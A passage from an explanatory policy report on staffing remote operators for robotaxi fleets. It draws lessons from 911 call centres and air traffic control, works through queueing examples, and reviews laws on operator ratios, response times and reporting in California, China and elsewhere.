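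A better schedule can't make up for a severe shortage, though. In *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026), the Los Angeles police calculated that handling 332 calls an hour would require 100 call takers over each 24-hour period. On three days in August 2025, they assigned between 28 and 34, with some help from staff on the non-emergency line.

### What chronic shortages do to service

Some large cities miss the standard by a wide margin. Duncan (2026) reports in *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency* that callers in life-threatening situations across the country routinely wait on hold. The table compares Oakland and Los Angeles with two places that met the standard, King County in Washington state and San Diego, using statistics from King County and reporting on San Diego by inewsource (2026).

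| Call centre | Period | Answered within 15 s |
|---|---|---|
| King County, 11 centres | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 95–98% |
| San Diego police | 2025 | 94% |
| Oakland police | 2024 | 54% |
| Los Angeles police | Three days in August 2025 | 44–65% |

Hiring does help. San Diego's police missed the standard from 2021 to 2024 and met it after filling vacancies. In Portland, Oregon, the average wait fell from 77 seconds in 2022 to 18 seconds as vacancies fell from about 33 to six (Zielinski, 2026, *Portland 911 call wait times improving, audit finds*).

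But hiring is slow. A new call taker in Los Angeles needs about a year to qualify fully, and nearly half of Portland's trainees leave before they finish. Robot operators may need less training, but a robot fleet can grow much faster than a city's population. Pony.ai's fleet, for example, roughly tripled in less than a year.

Long waits can also create more work. Oakland's callers are more likely to hang up then, and staff have to call them back. If nobody answers and the system has a precise enough location, the department's policy is to send an officer. Other callers keep redialling. Duncan describes a woman in Oakland with a severe haemorrhage who called on two phones at once and got no answer on either. FireRescue1 reports that two colleagues in South Carolina had to call three or four times before someone picked up.

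The Los Angeles police received about 2.95 million 911 calls in 2024 and answered 2.40 million, leaving 19% unanswered. Many of the unanswered calls may have been misdials or repeat calls, but a centre that measured only the calls it answered would still leave out some of the people it served worst.

Pressure to answer quickly may also make the answers worse. An anonymous employee quoted in *Milwaukee 911 investigation* (Kraemer, 2026) says that the city's call takers put speed ahead of information. A 99-year-old woman there had waited hours for the police despite two calls. The case doesn't prove a pattern, but a robot company that rewards operators only for speed would run the same risk.

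Shortages in air traffic control affect the public differently, because managers can reduce traffic to match the number of controllers. In June 2026, the FAA extended relief measures for short-staffed airports in the Northeast (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief*). Since 2023, such relief has let airlines cut flights in the New York area without losing their take-off and landing slots.

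Reducing traffic doesn't remove all the strain on staff. *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 400 self-identified controllers warned that the system was at breaking point. They chose to come forward, so they may not be typical. The shortage continued in November, when *'One of the highest-stress occupations'* (John, 2026) noted that the FAA can hire only US citizens, while some other countries recruit controllers abroad.

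### What call centres do in a surge

Emergency call centres can't postpone emergencies, so they move staff from less urgent work. In Oakland, call takers can put a non-emergency caller on hold to answer a 911 call. In Los Angeles, staff on the non-emergency line have to answer any waiting 911 calls first. The police there opposed a separate team for non-emergency calls because it would take this help away. A robot company could similarly move operators from checking whether cars are clean to helping cars that are blocking traffic, provided it has certified them for both tasks.

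Centres can also arrange for a neighbouring centre to take calls they can't answer. This works well if only one of them is busy, but a storm or an earthquake can overwhelm both. The neighbour's staff may have to relay details to the first city's dispatchers, which takes time. Waymo's pool of operators covers cities that are far apart, so a single disaster is less likely to overwhelm it.

Another option is to sort callers automatically. In 2024, Kansas City planned a phone menu that would connect callers directly to the police, fire or ambulance service. Callers had been waiting on hold for an average of 40 seconds, KCUR (2024) reported. But the fire department said the menu would send its dispatchers more calls, and that the department wouldn't be ready for them even in six months. Some of the waiting would have moved to another queue. A robot company does the same if it cuts its operators'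 workload by sending more problems to field crews.

### How a robot company can use both methods

| | Air traffic control | Emergency calls | Robot company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it limit demand? | Yes, by delaying or rerouting flights | Very little | Yes, by running fewer robots |
| How does it plan capacity? | Workload in each sector | Calls per hour and a target answer time | Requests per hour and a target wait |
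| How much warning does it get? | Often an hour or more | Often none | Hours for a storm, none for a power cut |
| What happens in a shortage? | Fewer or later flights | Longer waits and unanswered calls | Fewer robots in service, or longer waits |

Suppose a company has ten operators and wants them busy no more than 70% of the time. In the running example, each robot takes up 4.8% of an operator's time, so the company can run up to 147 robots. If it expects heavy rain to halve the time a robot works between requests, each robot will take up 9.1%, and the limit will fall to 77. The company should withdraw 70 robots before the rain starts, much as air traffic managers hold aircraft before a sector overloads. Zoox lists reducing the number of available cars as one option when operators are too busy, and Waymo reduced its fleet before the San Francisco storm of November 2026.

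A limit like this can't prevent a surge that nobody predicts. When a power cut puts out the traffic lights, the robots are already on the road, and the company, like a 911 centre, needs spare operators or other staff who can start answering requests within minutes.

Withdrawing robots costs the company fares, so managers may delay it, as Waymo did during the power cut. An alert value that automatically triggers a cut in the number of robots in service would make delay harder.

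Waymo also needs a target for answering its telephone lines. San Francisco's dispatchers once spent 53 minutes on a single call to the company's hotline, while their own profession aims to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds. Waymo could staff that line using the same methods as a 911 centre, and it would need the most spare capacity when its remote operators were also busiest.

### Where the comparison fails

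Air traffic managers have to act before a sector fills up because aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A waiting aircraft can circle, but it uses fuel and still needs a controller to keep it clear of other traffic. Most ground robots can stop, so a company can safely let them queue for an operator if they are out of the way. But a robotaxi on a tram line can't wait long without causing harm, and stopping on a motorway can itself be dangerous.

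The FAA can also stop new flights when its own equipment fails. *Questions about FAA funding roil Capitol Hill after nationwide ground stop* (Rose and Gringlas, 2026) reports that the agency grounded planes nationwide in November 2026 after a communications breakdown. Most of those planes were already parked safely. When Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, they were on the road with passengers inside, so preventing new trips would not have helped them.

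Pilots and callers can explain what is wrong. A pilot can refuse an unsafe instruction and suggest another, and a caller can answer follow-up questions. A robot can send video and sensor data at once, but it often asks for help because its software can't identify what it has detected, so the operator has to work that out from the images. In Oakland, calls that needed an outside interpreter lasted five minutes longer than average, which shows how much communication affects handling time.

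Repeated reports of one problem are also easier to handle when they come from people than from robots. If 30 callers report the same fire, the first call gives dispatchers most of the information they need, and later calls may take only a few seconds each. If 30 cars stop at traffic lights that have lost power, each car may need its own answer unless the company can send one instruction to all of them, as Waymo now can.

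Finally, a software update can change overnight how every robot in a fleet behaves. The FAA kept its flight-time method for more than 20 years, and a call centre can reasonably use last year's calls to plan next month's shifts, but a robot company's records may become misleading as soon as it installs new software. An update that makes cars ask for confirmation at one more kind of junction could double the number of requests, even with the same fleet on the same streets. A company can guard against this by updating a few robots first, measuring how often they ask for help and how long each request takes, and recalculating its staffing before updating the rest.

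## Should the law limit how many robots one person covers?

A legal maximum would be easy to enforce, but it would be a poor way to control how long robots wait for help on an ordinary day, because that depends mainly on how often they request it. It would help more when many robots request help at once. China has set a maximum for driverless taxis. Germany, Japan and Britain have passed laws without one, and California considered one in 2026 but dropped it.

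### What the rules require

The table shows the main rules on remote staff and when each was adopted.

| Place | Rule | Maximum robots per person | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Transport ministry guidelines, 2023 | Three | The company needs the city's consent to use remote safety staff |
| Germany | Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 | None | The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone supervises it |
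| Japan | Road Traffic Act, amended in 2022 | None | The company must appoint a supervisor, on board or remote |
| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | None | A licensed company must detect and deal with problems during trips |
| California | AB 1777, passed in 2024 | None | Emergency officials must be able to reach a remote person within 30 seconds |
| California | SB 1246, passed in 2026 | None | The company must have technicians ready to go out to cars |

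China's number comes from trial guidelines, which are weaker than a statute. Pony.ai's forecast of 1:30 was ten times as high. The company may count different staff than the ministry meant, or cities may have accepted looser terms.

Germany's law describes what the supervisor must be able to do, such as switching the vehicle off or approving a manoeuvre it proposes. If the vehicle stops itself for safety, the supervisor must contact the passengers and make the scene safe without delay. A company with too few supervisors could therefore break the law without exceeding any ratio. Britain's Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations.

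### How California's ratio disappeared

SB 1246, a bill by California state senator Dave Cortese, originally proposed a stricter limit than any ratio a robotaxi company has disclosed. The March 2026 version required at least one operator for every three robotaxis at all times, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). A May amendment changed this to one for every five, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246*. In June, the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) recommended deleting the ratio.

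The committee's evidence for 1:5 was a study by Bogg and Birrell. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* found that people watching automated vehicles did best with five and could cope with up to nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and step in needlessly, which counts against the bill's original 1:3. But the study tested only watching, so it is weak evidence about operators who answer requests, as Waymo's do. The Assembly Committee on Transportation argued that the same research showed higher ratios were still safe, but the research supports this claim only up to about nine vehicles.

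For every 1,000 robotaxis, a 1:5 limit would require 200 operators on duty, compared with about 23 at Waymo's ratio of 1:43. At $40 an hour, the additional 177 operators would cost about $7,000 an hour, more than the bill's $5,000 fine for a violation. Unless officials counted each hour or each car separately, a company could have saved money by paying the fine. The March version also had a stronger penalty, under which a company could lose its permit or part of its fleet after three violations.

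The governor signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. After the ratio was removed, the bill still required companies to have enough staff for remote operators to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarizes the final law as applying the staffing duty only to the technicians who go out to cars.

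For remote help, the final law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous sessions. If the number of operators sets that maximum, a company with 70 operators needs capacity for only 70 sessions, and a 71st car that needs help at the same time still has to wait.

The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a US licence, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This requirement doesn't appear to cover people who only advise cars, so Waymo could keep its operators in the Philippines.

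In September 2026, Minneapolis was preparing to consider going further by requiring a paid driver in every driverless car, according to *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars* (Timar-Wilcox, 2026). That rule would end any saving on drivers, however few remote operators a company needed.

### What regulators did after the failures

In May 2026, California's utilities commission asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, how it limits the effects of a disruption and what it tells passengers. On 14 August, the commission's staff approved the company's expansion into more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the San Francisco power cut. Huneycutt (2026) explains in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* that staff could only check Waymo's passenger safety plan against existing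 requirements. These require a timely response to passengers who call for help but don't specify a number of operators. The commission is considering wider policy separately.

On 31 March, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, to investigate remote assistance. He also promised a bill with standards for operators' location and qualifications, signal delay and reporting. His outline didn't include a ratio, although he had asked the companies for theirs in February. There was no public sign of the bill by early December.

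Two other bills deal with the effects of poor staffing. The AV Safety Data Act, which Senator Edward Markey (2026) introduced in January, would make companies report their mileage, unplanned stops and injuries. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for keeping robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). A third bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, could undo California's work, because the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April would have overridden all state and local laws on automated vehicles. Each bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

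China acted faster and more bluntly. Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported in April that China had stopped issuing new permits after the Wuhan failure. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* says companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or enter new cities. The suspension applied even to companies whose cars had kept running. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities resumed issuing permits after a safety review, and that Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen.

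China has used this power for reasons other than safety. Bloomberg reports that regulators also froze approvals for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

### Two fleets with the same ratio

An inspector can check a fixed maximum by counting the operators on duty and the cars on the road, without understanding the company's software. A maximum also limits how far companies can compete by cutting staff. If one company halves its operators and has no serious trouble for a year, its competitors will be tempted to follow, because they would save money immediately and the harm may not appear until the next citywide power cut.

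Cortese similarly objects that each operator is responsible for dozens of vehicles. The bill's sponsor, the union SEIU California, also wants the new jobs in the United States, so it has an interest in more staff as well as in safety.

To see what a limit of 1:20 would do, suppose two fleets both have 20 robots per operator, and each request takes an average of 1.5 minutes to answer. Each robot asks for help every 30 minutes in one fleet and every five hours in the other. The table uses the machine-repair model for ordinary days. For the surge, it assumes that every robot asks at the same moment and each answer takes exactly 1.5 minutes.

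| | Asks every 30 minutes | Asks every 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's utilisation at 1:20 | 84% | 10% |
| Average wait at 1:20 | 4.2 min | 9 s |
| Longest wait at 1:20 if all ask at once | 28.5 min | 28.5 min |
| Ratio that gives an average wait of about one minute | 1:10 | 1:82 |
| Longest wait at that ratio if all ask at once | 13.5 min | About 2 hours |

On ordinary days, the limit is too loose for the first fleet, which can legally leave robots waiting for more than four minutes. It is too strict for the second, which could cover four times as many robots per operator and still keep the average wait to about a minute. The limit would prevent the second fleet's company from saving on operators as its robots improve. The Assembly Committee on Transportation raised this problem when it warned against fixing a ratio in law based on today's vehicles.

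At 1:5, the second fleet's operators would each have about 1.5 minutes of work an hour, which could make them less alert.

In a surge, however, the two fleets perform equally badly. Once every robot needs help, the wait for the last one depends on the ratio and the length of each answer, regardless of how often the robots need help on an ordinary day. A company with excellent robots has the most to gain from a high ratio, so it could also have the longest queue in an emergency. This is the best argument for a legal maximum, and critics who look only at ordinary requests miss it.

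Companies could also meet a limit by changing what they count, such as by including off-duty operators. SB 1246 partly prevented this by applying its ratio "at all times", but the Assembly Committee on Transportation pointed out that nobody outside Waymo knew how many of its 3,000 cars were operating at once.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike, although their jobs are very different. Someone driving one car remotely cannot cover the five that a 1:5 limit allows, and the same limit may be wasteful for someone who answers an occasional question. The foundation prefers performance-based rules, which set a required result and let the company choose how to achieve it.

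### Maximum response times

California already has a performance rule for telephone calls. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. The industry's trade association wanted lawmakers to see how the rule worked before they considered a ratio.

If the rule had applied in 2025, Waymo would have needed enough hotline staff to prevent the long holds during the power cut. But a company could answer a call within the 30-second limit and still leave the car where it was for half an hour.

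AB 1777 also lets officials send a message marking an area that robotaxis must avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away, according to Plural Policy. With this power, San Francisco could have ordered Waymo's cars out of the dark streets in mid-afternoon, hours before the company suspended its service. Cars waiting for permission to cross a junction would still have needed an operator's answer before leaving.

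A limit on how long cars wait for help would be more direct, but the period it covers matters. Suppose a company must answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds each month, and its cars send a million requests. If 7,000 answers were late during one power cut, that would be only 0.7% of the total, and the company could easily meet its target. A limit for each hour and each city would catch the failure. It would also need accuracy checks so that operators didn't meet it by guessing.

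### A required surge test

A regulator could require a company to show that it can handle a sudden rush of requests before it adds more cars. For example, the company could simulate a power cut by sending its control room hundreds of artificial requests and measuring how long operators took to answer the last one.

For Waymo, a test with 800 cars would have been close to the 829 that were in the affected area at some point that day. If all 70 operators it later reported were free and qualified to help, answering each car once would take nearly six minutes at 30 seconds per answer. At two minutes per answer, it would take 23 minutes, and many cars would then reach another dark traffic light and send another request. A 1:20 limit would have required about 150 operators for 3,000 cars, which would roughly halve those times.

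Waymo could also have passed a surge test by making its cars request confirmation less often, as it did after the power cut. This is an advantage over a fixed ratio, which would have required the extra operators even if the cars no longer needed them. Of the alternatives, a surge test would have been the most likely to expose the problem in advance, because the confirmations had caused no trouble in smaller power cuts.

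The test covers only the emergency the regulator chooses. A company that passed the power-cut test could still fail as Baidu did in Wuhan, where the cars probably lost their connection. A regulator would need to test for lost connections too, and keep some scenarios secret so that companies couldn't prepare only for the ones they expect.

### Fleet growth tied to performance

Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules. It can now also reduce the company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person on board. These options make it easier for the DMV to act on a warning before a disaster.

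Such a warning had come in June 2025, when Waymo's hotline failed San Francisco's dispatchers. The DMV still approved a larger operating area for Waymo on 21 November, a month before the power cut. If growth had depended on performance, Waymo would first have had to prove that its hotline worked, though that alone wouldn't have revealed the problem with dark traffic lights.

Holding back growth would also delay any benefits for those who supported Waymo's expansion, including groups representing blind people and campaigners against drunk driving. A rule based on each company's record would at least spare companies that perform well, unlike China's nationwide halt.

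### Compulsory reporting

Any rule based on performance needs figures that officials can check. SB 1246 will require quarterly data on technicians' response times and on how companies respond to stopped cars and fleetwide failures. Earlier versions also required records of how companies staff and assign their remote operators, but the summary of the final law doesn't include this requirement. Without those records, officials could see that a technician arrived late but not that the car had first waited ten minutes for a remote operator.

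The law also requires companies to tell local dispatchers where their cars are during a fleetwide failure. In December 2025, this would have given San Francisco a list of stopped cars without its staff having to phone Waymo. But the June version of the bill defined such a failure so broadly that a problem with a few cars could count, and the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned that dispatchers might receive too many notices about minor incidents.

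Before the power cut, a reporting law would have required Waymo to publish figures it considered trade secrets, such as how often its cars stopped and how long they waited. Those figures might have looked reassuring every quarter, because they would have covered only the smaller power cuts that its operators had handled.
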